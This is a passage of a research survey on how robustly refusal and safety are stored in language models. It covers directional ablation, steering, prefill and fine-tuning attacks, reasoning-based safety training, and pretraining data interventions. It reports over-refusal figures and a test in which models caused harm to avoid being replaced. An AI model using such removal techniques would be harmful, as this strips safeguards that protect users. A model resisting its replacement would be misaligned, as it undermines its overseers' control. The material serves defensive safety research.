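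2. Add it to the list of directions from earlier rounds, provided it isn't just a mixture of them.
3. Train the model to refuse 5,000 harmful requests while removing every listed direction at all layers and tokens.
4. During the same training, keep its predictions on 4,700 harmless requests close to the original model's, with nothing removed.

The directions aren't at right angles, so removing them in turn can undo earlier removals. Take the activation $(3,4,5)$ and the directions $(1,0,0)$ and $(1,1,0)$. Removing the first leaves $(0,4,5)$, and then removing the second leaves $(-2,2,5)$, which again has a component along the first. Coalson and Hong avoid this by removing the whole space that the directions span:

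$$a' = a - Q_k Q_k^{\top}a$$

The columns of $Q_k$ are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the $k$ directions found so far. In the example, this leaves $(0,0,5)$. After ten rounds, the researchers keep the copy that performed best against attacks on a separate set of requests.

Coalson and Hong compared this method with a variant that removes only the newest direction in each round. In both versions of Llama 3 8B, adding any one of five directions made the model refuse more than a fifth of ordinary requests, so both had several directions that could trigger refusal. But when they removed the directions cumulatively, until all ten were gone, the fully trained model gave harmful answers only 1% of the time, compared with 97% for the variant. The variant could rely on an older direction in every round, so its training never required a mechanism outside the whole set.

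The tenth round trains the model to refuse without any of the ten directions, so the test behind the 1% result largely repeats a training condition on new requests. The result shows that refusal can rest on something outside the ten directions, not that the model has ten backups. Nobody has identified what that something is.

Only some of the ten directions seem to be involved in normal refusals. The first five had cosine similarities of 0.07 to 0.08 with activations on harmful requests, compared with at most 0.03 on harmless ones. The last five had similarities near zero, so removing them barely changes the activations. Coalson and Hong suggest that the model learned in later rounds to refuse through nonlinear mechanisms that a search for directions can't capture. The search may also have found directions that can trigger refusal when added but that the model doesn't normally use.

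A fresh search of the finished model is a more independent test. The table gives harmful answers after removing one newly computed direction, with the result for the difference-in-means direction first and the optimized direction second:

| Model | Original | LAT | DeepRefusal | Progressive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 66.5%, 63.5% | 7.0%, 3.0% | 1.0%, 2.5% | 1.5%, 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.0%, 93.0% | 51.5%, 23.5% | 16.0%, 37.5% | 0.0%, 17.0% |
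| Gemma 2 2B | 91.0%, 93.0% | 56.5%, 37.0% | 0.0%, 22.0% | 0.0%, 1.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.0%, 44.0% | 0.0%, 0.5% | 9.0%, 6.5% | 0.0%, 0.0% |

The progressive method did best overall, but removing one fresh direction from the Llama 3 model it trained did more damage than removing all ten training directions together. Coalson and Hong didn't test removing several fresh directions at once, which could do more damage. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that removing one direction from Qwen 3 models with 8 billion or more parameters had little effect, while removing at least three from the 8B model raised the rate of harmful answers above 50%.

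Progressive training evidently also made safety harder to isolate in the weights. Coalson and Hong used Wei and colleagues' two-ranking method to locate safety-related parts of the weights, then disabled them. In three of the four original models, this raised the attack success rate to at least 85% while general accuracy fell by less than 8%. After progressive training, accuracy had to fall by about 19% before the rate first passed 85%. In Llama 3, the rate was only 78% even after accuracy fell by nearly 25%. However, some of these attack success rates come from models too damaged to be of much use.

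### Costs and remaining weak spots

The progressive method takes about two forward and two backward passes per training step, compared with one of each for DeepRefusal. It lowered general accuracy by less than one percentage point in all five models that Coalson and Hong tested. The effect on over-refusal was less even. The table shows the share of the 50 XSTest requests that each model answered:

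| Model | Original | LAT | DeepRefusal | Progressive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 72% | 10% | 60% | 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98% | 60% | 70% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 98% | 76% | 34% | 88% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 74% | 62% | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 94% | 86% | 72% | 96% |

These figures cast doubt on some of the ablation results. The Llama-2 model trained with LAT kept nearly all its refusals after ablation, but it also refused 90% of the harmless look-alike prompts. The Llama 3 model trained with the progressive method is stronger evidence for redundancy, because it kept most of its refusals without refusing many more harmless prompts.

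Resisting prompt attacks may not require such redundancy. Across five models and six attacks, the average success rate was 1.6% for the progressive method and 2.1% for LAT, a difference that was just short of statistically significant. Llama 3 trained with LAT resisted these attacks almost as well as the version trained with the progressive method, even though removing one direction made it answer half of the harmful requests. The progressive method was also less effective in Gemma 2 9B against an attack that disguises the request by rearranging its words, which succeeded 21.5% of the time. Coalson and Hong didn't test models that reason before answering, and they caution that such models may refuse through different mechanisms.

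The largest weakness was in token depth. When testers began the answer with 5 to 25 tokens of a compliant opening, Llama 3 trained with the progressive method gave harmful answers 83.5% to 87.5% of the time, while both Gemma models and Qwen did so at most 5.5% of the time. DeepRefusal without recovery examples had the same problem in Llama 3. Ablation produced no harmful answers, but a harmful opening produced them 83.7% of the time. Adding recovery examples to the training data lowered that rate to 0.4%. Spreading refusal over more directions evidently doesn't teach a model to stop once it has started to answer, so depth across directions and depth across tokens may need separate training.

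## Whether reasoning-based training spreads safety through general reasoning

Progressive training builds extra refusal mechanisms by disabling the ones a model already has. Reasoning-based training instead has the model use its chain of thought, the text it writes before answering, to decide whether to help. If a model judged a request for help with a burglary using the same internal parts it uses for algebra, its safety might depend on so much of the model that nobody could remove it easily.

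### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI used a method called deliberative alignment to train its reasoning models o1 and o3. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how it works. Each category of sensitive request has a written specification of which answers are safe. The supervised stage has four steps:

1. A program adds the relevant specification to a request, with an instruction to consult it before answering.
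2. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought that refers to the specification, decides whether to comply or refuse, and answers.
3. Another reasoning model, which also sees the specification, filters out examples with unsafe answers.
4. The model in training learns to produce the recorded reasoning and answer from the original request alone.

The specification is missing in the last step, so the model has to learn the policy well enough to recall it. A reinforcement learning stage then rewards the model for refusing or complying correctly.

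### TARS, an open recipe

OpenAI didn't publish the full details, so *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* developed an open recipe called TARS. It starts from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 chat model that wasn't trained to reason. In the first stage, the model imitates about 3,600 chains of thought and answers that DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, wrote for 1,000 harmful requests. The examples don't all have to be safe. This stage is kept short so that the model still tries varied lines of reasoning during the reinforcement learning that follows.

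The second stage uses 2,000 requests, some harmful, some harmless, and some harmless but suspicious-looking. The reward is

$$r = r_f \cdot \begin{cases} r_s & \text{for harmful requests}\\ r_n & \text{for harmless requests}\end{cases}$$

where $r_f$ is 1 if the markers around the reasoning are in place and 0 otherwise, and $r_n$ is a helpfulness score. The safety reward $r_s$ comes from a classifier that rates the answer's harmfulness from 0 to 1. It is 1 if the highest rating is below 0.1, and otherwise 1 minus that rating, so an answer rated 0.6 earns 0.4. When the researchers trained on harmful requests alone, the model's responses became very short and it started refusing harmless requests too.

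TARS achieved a better trade-off between safety and avoiding needless refusals than imitation of reasoning, DPO or the same reinforcement learning without reasoning. The trained model also reasoned longer about less clear-cut requests, averaging 290 tokens on hate speech and 457 on advice it might not be qualified to give. *SAVeR$^2$* has since applied reasoning-based safety training to a model with 671 billion parameters.

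Two of the TARS measurements suggest that the written reasoning isn't solely responsible for the model's safety. Before the model wrote anything, its activations separated attack prompts from suspicious-looking harmless requests better than the comparison models' activations did. This separation was measured in a two-dimensional projection, which can distort distances. The second measurement used an attack that often disrupted the reasoning format, leaving 31% of responses without the marker that ends the reasoning. Of these responses, 83.8% were still safe, compared with 92.8% of the others.

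### Safe completions

With GPT-5, OpenAI replaced the choice between complying and refusing with what it calls safe completions. The supervised examples now show three kinds of response: a full answer, a limited answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. Asked about the most effective methods of car thieves, for instance, the model may give only a broad overview. In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward is

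$$r = h\cdot s,$$

where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is compliance with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. A detailed but clearly dangerous answer has $s = 0$ and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A bare refusal with $h = 0.2$ and $s = 1$ earns 0.2, and a safe overview with $h = 0.6$ earns 0.6.

Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in whether their safety training used refusals or safe completions. The model trained on safe completions gave safer answers when the user's intent was unclear, and about equally safe answers otherwise. Human reviewers rated 90% of its answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found its answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%.

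These experiments measured only the models' outputs, so they don't show whether safe-completion training changes where safety is stored. The usual ablation test counts refusals, but a safe-completion model often gives a limited answer instead of refusing, so researchers would have to measure how harmful its answers become after ablation.

TARS and safe-completion training both base their safety and helpfulness rewards on the final answer, not the reasoning. If the final answer is the same, a chain of thought that determines it therefore earns the same reward as one that justifies a decision the model had already made.

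### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that the model makes its safety decision in the chain of thought, using the same mechanisms it uses for other problems. If so, changing a small set of weights or directions should not remove its refusals without also harming its reasoning. Suppose such a change lowers refusals of harmful requests from 95% to 10%. A fall in mathematics accuracy from 90% to 30% would fit the hypothesis, while a fall to 88% would contradict it.

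Neither result would be conclusive. A model could reason about a request with its general machinery but turn the conclusion into a refusal through one narrow connection, so cutting that connection would stop the refusals and leave reasoning intact. A model could also withstand the intervention because it has several specialized refusal mechanisms, as Coalson and Hong's models may have. Lower reasoning scores after training are also inconclusive. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) reports that one method lowered Qwen3 8B's average reasoning score from 81.3% to 61.4%, but this could happen whether or not safety and reasoning share machinery.

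### Attempts to remove refusal from reasoning models

GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, shows the strongest resistance to ablation. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) computed refusal directions at different positions and removed them one at a time. Removing the direction from the end of the prompt turned only 4% of refusals on new requests into coherent answers, and removing the one from the last token of the chain of thought turned none. Removing a direction averaged over the whole chain of thought stopped 88% of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent.

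The hypothesis predicts the incoherence, but general damage could also explain it, because an average over a long text may capture what the model needs to write any text. Reblitz-Richardson removed only one direction at a time, so the 4% could also reflect specialized backup mechanisms.

Results from ordinary chat models weaken the case further, because refusal can be hard to remove, and entangled with another ability, even in a model that doesn't reason before answering. Removing one direction lowered the refusal rate from 57.5% to zero in OLMo 3 7B and from 100% to zero in Qwen 2.5 7B, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, it also reduced accuracy on 48 moral judgments from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions left accuracy almost unchanged.

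Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tested the role of the chain of thought more directly. They used a Llama 8B model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and 100 harmful requests that it always refused. They steered the model by shifting its activations away from refusal, and varied what happened to the chain of thought:

| Chain of thought | Steering during the answer | Harmful requests answered |
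|---|---|---|
| Original, kept fixed | Yes | 39–43% |
| Removed | Yes | 70% |
| Written anew under steering | Yes | 94% |
| Taken from the steered run | No | 48% |

Steering worked less well when the original reasoning stayed in place, so that reasoning evidently helped the model keep refusing. Reasoning written under steering also made the model answer about half the requests even when steering was off. Yang and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on both the activations and the chain of thought. However, the comparison does not include a run with neither reasoning nor steering, so part of the 70% may come from removing the reasoning.

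The 94% result counts against the hypothesis because, once the model could rewrite its reasoning, intervening on a single direction stopped nearly all refusals, much as in ordinary chat models. A chain of thought seems to protect refusal mainly when the intervention does not change its text. To test the full hypothesis, researchers would also need to check whether the steered model could still solve other problems.

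### Reasoning without safety

Training on mathematics and other reasoning tasks often makes models less safe, although better reasoning should tend to make them safer if safety relied on general reasoning. Li, Si and colleagues (2026) studied four models trained this way in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*. The models gave harmful answers to 23% to 45% of requests in one test. The researchers suspected that reasoning training had suppressed the models' safety mechanisms without removing them.

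To check this in two of the models, they used the two-ranking method described earlier to find weights that mattered for reasoning but not for safety, and disabled them. Harmful answers became clearly less common, while disabling a random 20% of the weights had little effect. They then trained small adapters that moved the original model's activations on harmful requests toward those of the disabled version, and kept its activations on reasoning problems unchanged. The table shows results before and after this training, which they call SafeReAct:

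| Model | Harmful answers | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 33% → 0% | 88% → 87% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 45% → 1% | 92% → 91% |
| OpenThinker 7B | 43% → 0% | 93% → 91% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | 23% → 0% | 94% → 94% |

Disabling reasoning weights strengthened safety, which suggests that safety did not depend on them. A small adapter could also change safety almost independently of mathematical ability. Latif and colleagues restored safety while preserving reasoning, using only 30 different training prompts. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) reports that models that reason about both images and text also retain latent safe behavior, which steering the first steps of their reasoning can restore.

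It's less certain that SafeReAct restored an old mechanism. Li and colleagues computed the target activations with a safety reminder added to each request, so the adapters may have learned the effect of the reminder. They also say the R1-distilled models weren't built on safety-tuned models, so these models would have little earlier safety tuning to restore. OpenThinker is the better example because it does come from a safety-tuned model. Li and colleagues found few needless refusals, but they detected refusals by searching for standard phrases, a method that caught only 36% of refusals in Yang and colleagues' hand-labeled sample.

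These models learned to reason about subjects other than safety, so the results show that reasoning training doesn't automatically make a model safe. They don't show whether a model trained to reason about a safety policy would use the same internal mechanisms for safety as for general reasoning.

Comparisons across models are also only weak evidence, because a capable model may be able to reason about safety but not do so if its training never rewarded it. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that capability and safety were sometimes positively and sometimes negatively correlated among models from the same organization. The correlation averaged −0.14 for tests of misalignment and 0.26 for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training.

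Training on safe answers may not teach a model to judge safety either. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, gave two reasoning models supervised safety training and then reinforcement learning. Both models gave safer answers, but one got worse at judging whether a given answer was safe, and the other stayed near chance. A model that had learned to apply a safety policy in general should have improved at both tasks. When the researchers trained models only to judge their own answers, the models also answered harmful requests more safely, so judgment can influence behavior even if standard training doesn't produce that effect.

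### Whether the written reasoning causes the decision

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested whether a model's decision to refuse or answer can be detected before it starts reasoning. For GPT-OSS-20B and three other open reasoning models, they trained a linear classifier on the model's activations at the first token of the chain of thought. Given two harmful requests, one that the model would refuse and one that it would answer, the classifier ranked the pair correctly 84% to 95% of the time. The first word of the chain of thought predicted almost nothing about whether the model would refuse. The signal in the activations was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near its end, where standard chat models also carry their refusal signal.

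A predictable outcome doesn't prove that the reasoning is idle, because careful reasoning about an obviously harmful request should nearly always end in refusal. The researchers therefore also cut chains of thought short and had the model write eight final answers from each. If a share $q$ of these were refusals, they computed

$$V = 4q(1-q),$$

which is 0 when all eight answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. Coin flips would give 0.875 on average. After the first 20% of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2 in every model. The models often seemed to change their minds later, with sentences that leaned toward refusal after others that leaned toward helping, or the reverse. About 74% of these switches came when at least 95% of the possible answers already had the same outcome.

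The first fifth of the reasoning could still have determined the outcome. But turning reasoning off altogether left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request. Where reasoning changed the outcome, it made a model better at either refusing harmful requests or answering harmless ones, but never both.

Other experiments show that the content of the chain of thought can affect the answer. Reblitz-Richardson inserted reasoning into GPT-OSS-20B's chain of thought that argued for the opposite decision. The model then refused all seven harmless requests and answered six of ten harmful ones, or five of ten in a repeat. The samples are small, but the results are compatible with those of Ri and colleagues, because the answer may depend on the chain of thought even if the model usually writes one that agrees with its first inclination.

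Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, found a similar pattern in four models' responses to 1,000 harmful requests. The reasoning mostly stayed safe throughout, and when it turned harmful, the answer usually did too. They contrast this with mathematics, where models can follow a wrong idea, detect the mistake and recover. Their method resembles recovery training applied to the chain of thought. It rewards a model for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning and separately for giving a safe answer. The trained model better resists attacks that plant harmful reasoning, perhaps because its answer no longer has to match the text before it.

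Reasoning may improve safety more when the harm isn't obvious. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), models had to piece together a harmful aim from information scattered through a long text. More reasoning made them safer at every text length, most of all on the most demanding tasks, but they still gave some unsafe answers. Most requests in Ri and colleagues' study didn't require this kind of inference, which could explain why reasoning changed so few outcomes there.

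### Telling general reasoning from a longer trigger

Most of these results fit a simpler account, in which the model recognizes a harmful topic when it reaches the end of the prompt, writes that the request breaks its policy, and then refuses because of what it has written. The chain of thought acts as a longer trigger for refusal. The refusal signal also persists in the text, which would explain why steering fails when the text stays fixed and succeeds when the model can rewrite it.

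High safety scores can't distinguish the two accounts. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) deliberately trains models to decide before they reason, and it made them much safer while largely preserving their reasoning ability. Better tests would change something that matters to one account and not to the other:

| Test | Result if the model uses general reasoning | Result if it has a longer trigger |
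|---|---|---|
| Disable a small part of the model, let it write new reasoning, and also have it apply harmless rules, such as a shop's refund policy | It gets worse at both tasks | It stops refusing but still applies the refund policy |
| Change a fact that matters under the safety policy, but keep the alarming words | The decision changes | The decision stays the same |
| Give it an unfamiliar policy that forbids an innocent topic | It refuses that topic | It mostly keeps refusing the old topics |

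The refund policy is a better comparison to safety than mathematics is, because it also requires the model to apply a written rule to a case. If the model makes safety decisions using general mechanisms for applying rules, damage to those mechanisms should affect both tasks, even if the model can still do arithmetic.

The models compared should also be trained from the same base model. GPT-OSS-20B differs from Llama and OLMo in size, design and training data, so its resistance to ablation may have nothing to do with reasoning. Reblitz-Richardson suggests training a version of a single base model to deliberate. Researchers could also train a second copy on the same requests and answers, with chains of thought of similar length that only repeat the verdict. If both copies refused equally often and their refusals were equally hard to ablate, the extra text would be enough to explain the resistance.

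## Putting safety data into pretraining

The methods described so far start from a finished base model, which has usually learned from a lot of harmful text. Developers can also change what the base model learns by removing harmful text from the pretraining data, rewriting or tagging it, or adding text that shows or discusses good behavior.

Each change might spread safety more widely through the model than late tuning does. A model that never learns how to pick a lock has no hidden ability to uncover. If harmful passages come with warnings, a model can learn to tell harmful text from harmless text while it forms the representations it uses for everything else. And if examples of good behavior accompany millions of ordinary web pages, the model learns that behavior in far more contexts than a fine-tuning dataset covers. Researchers have mostly tested these ideas indirectly, by fine-tuning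 the finished model on other data and measuring how much of its safety remains.

### Ignorance and refusal

A model that knows nothing about locks can't explain how to pick one, even if it is willing to help. Refusal is different because a model that refuses may still know how to pick a lock, and a little fine-tuning may be enough to make it explain.

*Deep Ignorance* tested how long models stay ignorant of knowledge related to biological weapons when it is filtered out of their pretraining data. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were pretrained on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter removed every document flagged for containing at least two terms from a list, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. A milder version used a small classifier to return some flagged documents to the final stage. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

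The unfiltered model correctly answered 43.6% of biology questions that other models couldn't guess from the answer choices alone, and the mildly filtered one answered 33.9%. Random guessing would give 25%. The filtered model scored one point lower on general knowledge and slightly higher on three other general tests.

Filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The post-training methods in the comparison, rerouting with and without latent adversarial training, withstood less than a tenth as much. The researchers left out tamper-resistant training, which rehearses such fine-tuning in advance, partly because earlier work had found that it damaged general ability. They acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, but they expect good training data to be expensive to collect. Adding false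 biology to the final training stage brought no clear further benefit and often raised the models' scores.

Filtering seems much less effective for refusals. *Deep Ignorance* also retested two smaller models from another group, one of them pretrained without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on harmful examples, and it was much easier to mislead with a prompt that contained several harmful answers. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that precise facts come from a small set of documents, so a filter can remove them, while a model can be rude or compliant without any special knowledge. A model that has never seen harmful text may also be worse at recognizing a harmful request.

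Even facts can be hard to remove if a model can work them out from other facts. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, demonstrated this in an artificial world of compounds and their effects. Naming a compound that causes a given harm counted as unsafe, but describing a compound's side effects did not. They pretrained small models on text about this world and tested whether the models would give unsafe answers:

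| Pretraining data | Unsafe answers after a compliant opening | Unsafe answers after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Unsafe statements rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Unsafe statements removed, regular safety verdicts added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The filtered model had evidently learned to reverse the statements about side effects. When those statements were also removed, both rates fell close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions dropped from 73.5% to 53.9%. The model trained with safety verdicts, a method described below, scored 75.0%.

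### Rewriting and tagging harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) kept much of the harmful material but changed its form. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful) and had a language model rewrite text scored 1 to 3 so that it explained the risks. In one example, a page about postcards of lynchings became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what the pictures show. They turned text scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and into articles about why such behavior is wrong.

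They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures of this material and gave all of them the same instruction tuning, which included refusals. Both the standard model and the full safety-pretrained one then almost never answered harmful requests. The difference appeared after further fine-tuning on school mathematics:

| Pretraining data | Harmful answers after fine-tuning on mathematics | Average of nine capability tests |
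|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Rewritten text added | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% | Not reported |
| Articles on moral reasons added | 20.0% | 42.9% |

So two models that refused about equally often lost their refusals at different rates, and such a comparison can reveal a difference in how deeply safety is stored. Filtering alone made refusals less durable, whereas the filtered model in *Deep Ignorance* was slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on harmful examples, so removing harmful text doesn't reliably protect refusals. But no model received the rewritten text and moral articles only after pretraining, so the table doesn't show that they had to be added earlier.

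Maini and colleagues compared using a warning tag in pretraining with using it only in instruction tuning. In pretraining, they inserted the tag, a special token, at random positions in harmful text, covering 5% of its length. When the model writes an answer, a search program called SafeBeam keeps several candidate continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag. After fine-tuning on mathematics, about 8% of answers were harmful with tags in pretraining, and about 30% with tags only in instruction tuning. The model with tags in pretraining was apparently also trained on the rewritten text, refusals and moral articles, while the other had standard pretraining, so the timing of the tags may explain only part of the gap.

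Li, Tang and colleagues place their tags more regularly. They split pretraining text into segments of about 100 words and follow each with a short verdict that labels it safe or names the kind of harm. An end-of-text marker follows each unsafe verdict, so the model learns to stop there. The answers used in fine-tuning contain the same kind of verdicts. The main model had 1.7 billion parameters and was pretrained on 100 billion tokens, and the researchers report that it kept its general capability.

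Another model was trained on verdicts only during fine-tuning. It recognized 80.4% of unsafe answers, compared with 91.2% for the model trained on verdicts throughout, which raised slightly more false alarms. Both models stayed safe after fine-tuning on harmless data. Fine-tuning on harmful data quickly erased the verdicts from the model that had learned them late, but not from the one that had learned them early. The gap in recognizing unsafe answers narrowed as model size increased from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, so very large models might gain less from early verdicts.

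The fine-tuning tests assumed that the developer still controlled the model, because the researchers mixed about 30 of the original tuning examples into the new data and began each answer with the marker that opens a verdict. Removing both measures raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to 20.8% after harmless fine-tuning and from 7.0% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning. Pretraining made the model more likely to keep writing verdicts after fine-tuning, but protection still depended on the model writing them, much as backtracking depends on its reset token.

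### When the data should enter

If early training shapes a model most, safety data should work best when included from the start. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, using the materials from *Safety Pretraining*. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, using only safe text until they added the rewritten text, refusals and tags. They added these after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens, or never.

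The best time to start adding safety data depended on how the model generated its answers. With ordinary sampling, the safest models began with safe text and received the safety data after 20% or 60% of training. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at about 20% worked best. With SafeBeam, which relies on the warning token, starting at 0% usually gave the safest answers, probably because the model had longer to learn what the token means. But against computer-optimized attacks, SafeBeam worked better when the safety data started at 20% or 60%.

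Models that started earlier also saw more safety data in total. But the 0% model, which saw the most, wasn't the safest everywhere, so timing probably has some effect of its own. Sam and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that a model may need a general grasp of language before it can learn more than superficial rules about safety.

Starting earlier did not reduce capability. The average score on seven tests was 37.2% for a start at 0% of pretraining, 36.7% at 20%, 35.6% at 60%, and 36.1% with safe text only. Models that started earlier were also slightly more likely to answer harmless requests under ordinary sampling.

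### Text about how AI systems behave

Pretraining data also contains stories, news and research about AI systems, much of it about systems that deceive people or escape from them. *Alignment Pretraining* tested whether a model learns to behave like the AI systems described in its training data. The researchers generated documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice, such as how to design its own successor, and takes the action its developers would want. These documents made up about 1% of the training tokens for a model with 6.9 billion parameters.

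On questions with an aligned and a misaligned option, the ordinary base model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, and the model with the added documents chose it 9% of the time. Removing most text about AI reduced the rate only to 31%. The added documents were based on these questions, but the rate fell similarly, from 40% to 6%, on questions not used to write them. After identical SFT and DPO, and with a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behavior, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option 34% of the time and the model with the added documents 9%.

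Adding the documents late in pretraining worked almost as well as including them throughout. Among tuned models, the misaligned rate was 13.2% with documents throughout pretraining and 15.2% with a tenth as many documents, added in the last 1% of base-model training. Average capability fell from 49% to 45% with documents throughout and to 47% with late ones. No model received the documents during fine-tuning, and the safety examples used there mostly concerned misuse by users, so the study doesn't compare teaching the same lesson in pretraining and in fine-tuning. The researchers report that the effect persisted after further training on harmless data. The documents didn't prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave more broadly.

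The effect may not carry over to larger models with extensive reasoning training. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described an experiment with a model the size of o4-mini. After standard pretraining, one copy trained on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about misbehaving AI, and a third on neither. All three then went through reasoning training with no safety examples. On the original questions, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the earlier study. In realistic conversations, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad ones behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the third. On tasks where the model acts as an agent, the copies did not differ significantly on average.

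OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make alignment a more prominent topic for the model. *Alignment Pretraining* reports a similarly odd result, in which the model trained on stories of misbehaving AI was less misaligned after tuning than the ordinary model. OpenAI used only 340 million tokens and added them after pretraining, so using more tokens or adding them earlier might have had a more lasting effect.

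Documents can also explain the principles a developer wants the model to follow. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model learns from documents that discuss its specification, a written account of how it should behave. In a small demonstration, two copies of Llama 3.1 8B learned from specifications that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences. The first specification explained them by affordability and the second by a liking for American things. Both copies were then fine-tuned identically on the cheese preferences alone. Afterward, the first copy preferred affordable art and transport, while the second favored pro-American positions in politics.

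The more serious test put models in charge of a company's email, where they discovered plans to replace them and had a chance to prevent this by causing harm. The table shows how often they did so:

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on examples with reasoning | Documents first, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the fine-tuning alone came close to the combined result. With the documents, Qwen 2.5 needed about one-fortieth as much fine-tuning data to reach the same rate. For Qwen3, the advantage disappeared when the fine-tuning included many examples with written reasoning, but both rates were then too close to zero for the test to distinguish the approaches. *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a similar sequence for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and credits the chat fine-tuning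 with making the traits robust.

### Why values and refusals came apart

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) make the closest comparison of early and late data. They wanted the model to learn the character of its future assistant from the beginning. Another language model wrote first-person comments on about 10% of the pretraining documents, covering all the harmful ones and an equal amount of harmless text. Each comment evaluates the preceding text against a written constitution. A special assistant token marks the change of speaker. The comments average 53 tokens and make up about 0.55% of the data.

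The main models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. One was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, one on the same comments only in the final stage, and one on them at both times. Two others were trained without the comments, and one of these also learned nothing from the harmful documents. All five received the same fine-tuning on answers written in the assistant's intended character.

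Early comments had the clearest effect on values. On moral dilemmas that the training hadn't covered, the model with early comments did 19 percentage points better than the one with late comments. The gap was only about 4 points between smaller models trained on 100 billion tokens. But late comments worked at least as well as early ones at helping the model resist attempts to get around its refusals.

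The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 60,000 chemistry examples. All the models made worse choices in the dilemmas and followed the constitution less closely, but those with early comments still did better than the others. Models trained with every method also became less resistant to harmful requests. On one test, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early comments gave no clear protection. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry data brought the rate back to about 2% and largely restored the models' values.

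The models probably learned to refuse mainly during fine-tuning, which was identical for all of them. That would explain why later training could erase refusals from every model. The comments taught the models to judge a text rather than decline a request. Maini and colleagues included refusal dialogues in pretraining and found that refusals lasted longer. However, when Minder and colleagues trained a smaller model on comments that also gave reasons for refusing, it became less resistant to attacks. The two studies also used different fine-tuning data, so the dialogues may not explain why their results differ.

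Even values taught during pretraining needed suitable fine-tuning to appear. Fine-tuning on ordinary answers, rather than answers in the assistant's character, removed most of the advantage on the dilemmas. But the pretraining content did affect the finished assistant. In another test, the researchers removed every fine-tuning example that cited certain articles of the constitution. The model that saw comments during pretraining still cited those articles at 21% of its usual rate, while the model without comments never did.

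The main drawback was the work of writing 51 million comments. Capability stayed about the same with early comments and dropped slightly with late ones. In the smaller experiments, models refused 14% to 17% of harmless prompts, compared with 33% for the released *Safety Pretraining* model. When Minder and colleagues applied their own fine-tuning to that model's base version, it refused only 17%, so much of the released model's over-refusal seems to have come from its original fine-tuning. However, attacks succeeded more often against the version they fine-tuned.

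### Evidence from inside the models

Safety behavior that persists under further training is only indirect evidence that safety is stored deeply. The chemistry examples may have changed the weights behind refusals more than those behind values simply because they taught the model to answer every request. Only two of these studies report looking at activations.

Sam and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the models' activations to separate safe from harmful web text. Introducing safety data earlier made the two kinds of text easier to separate, especially when the data included warning tokens, and they were easiest to separate in the last layer. But the model with the clearest separation wasn't the safest under ordinary sampling. As with harmfulness and refusal directions, a model can represent a distinction well but make little use of it when it answers.

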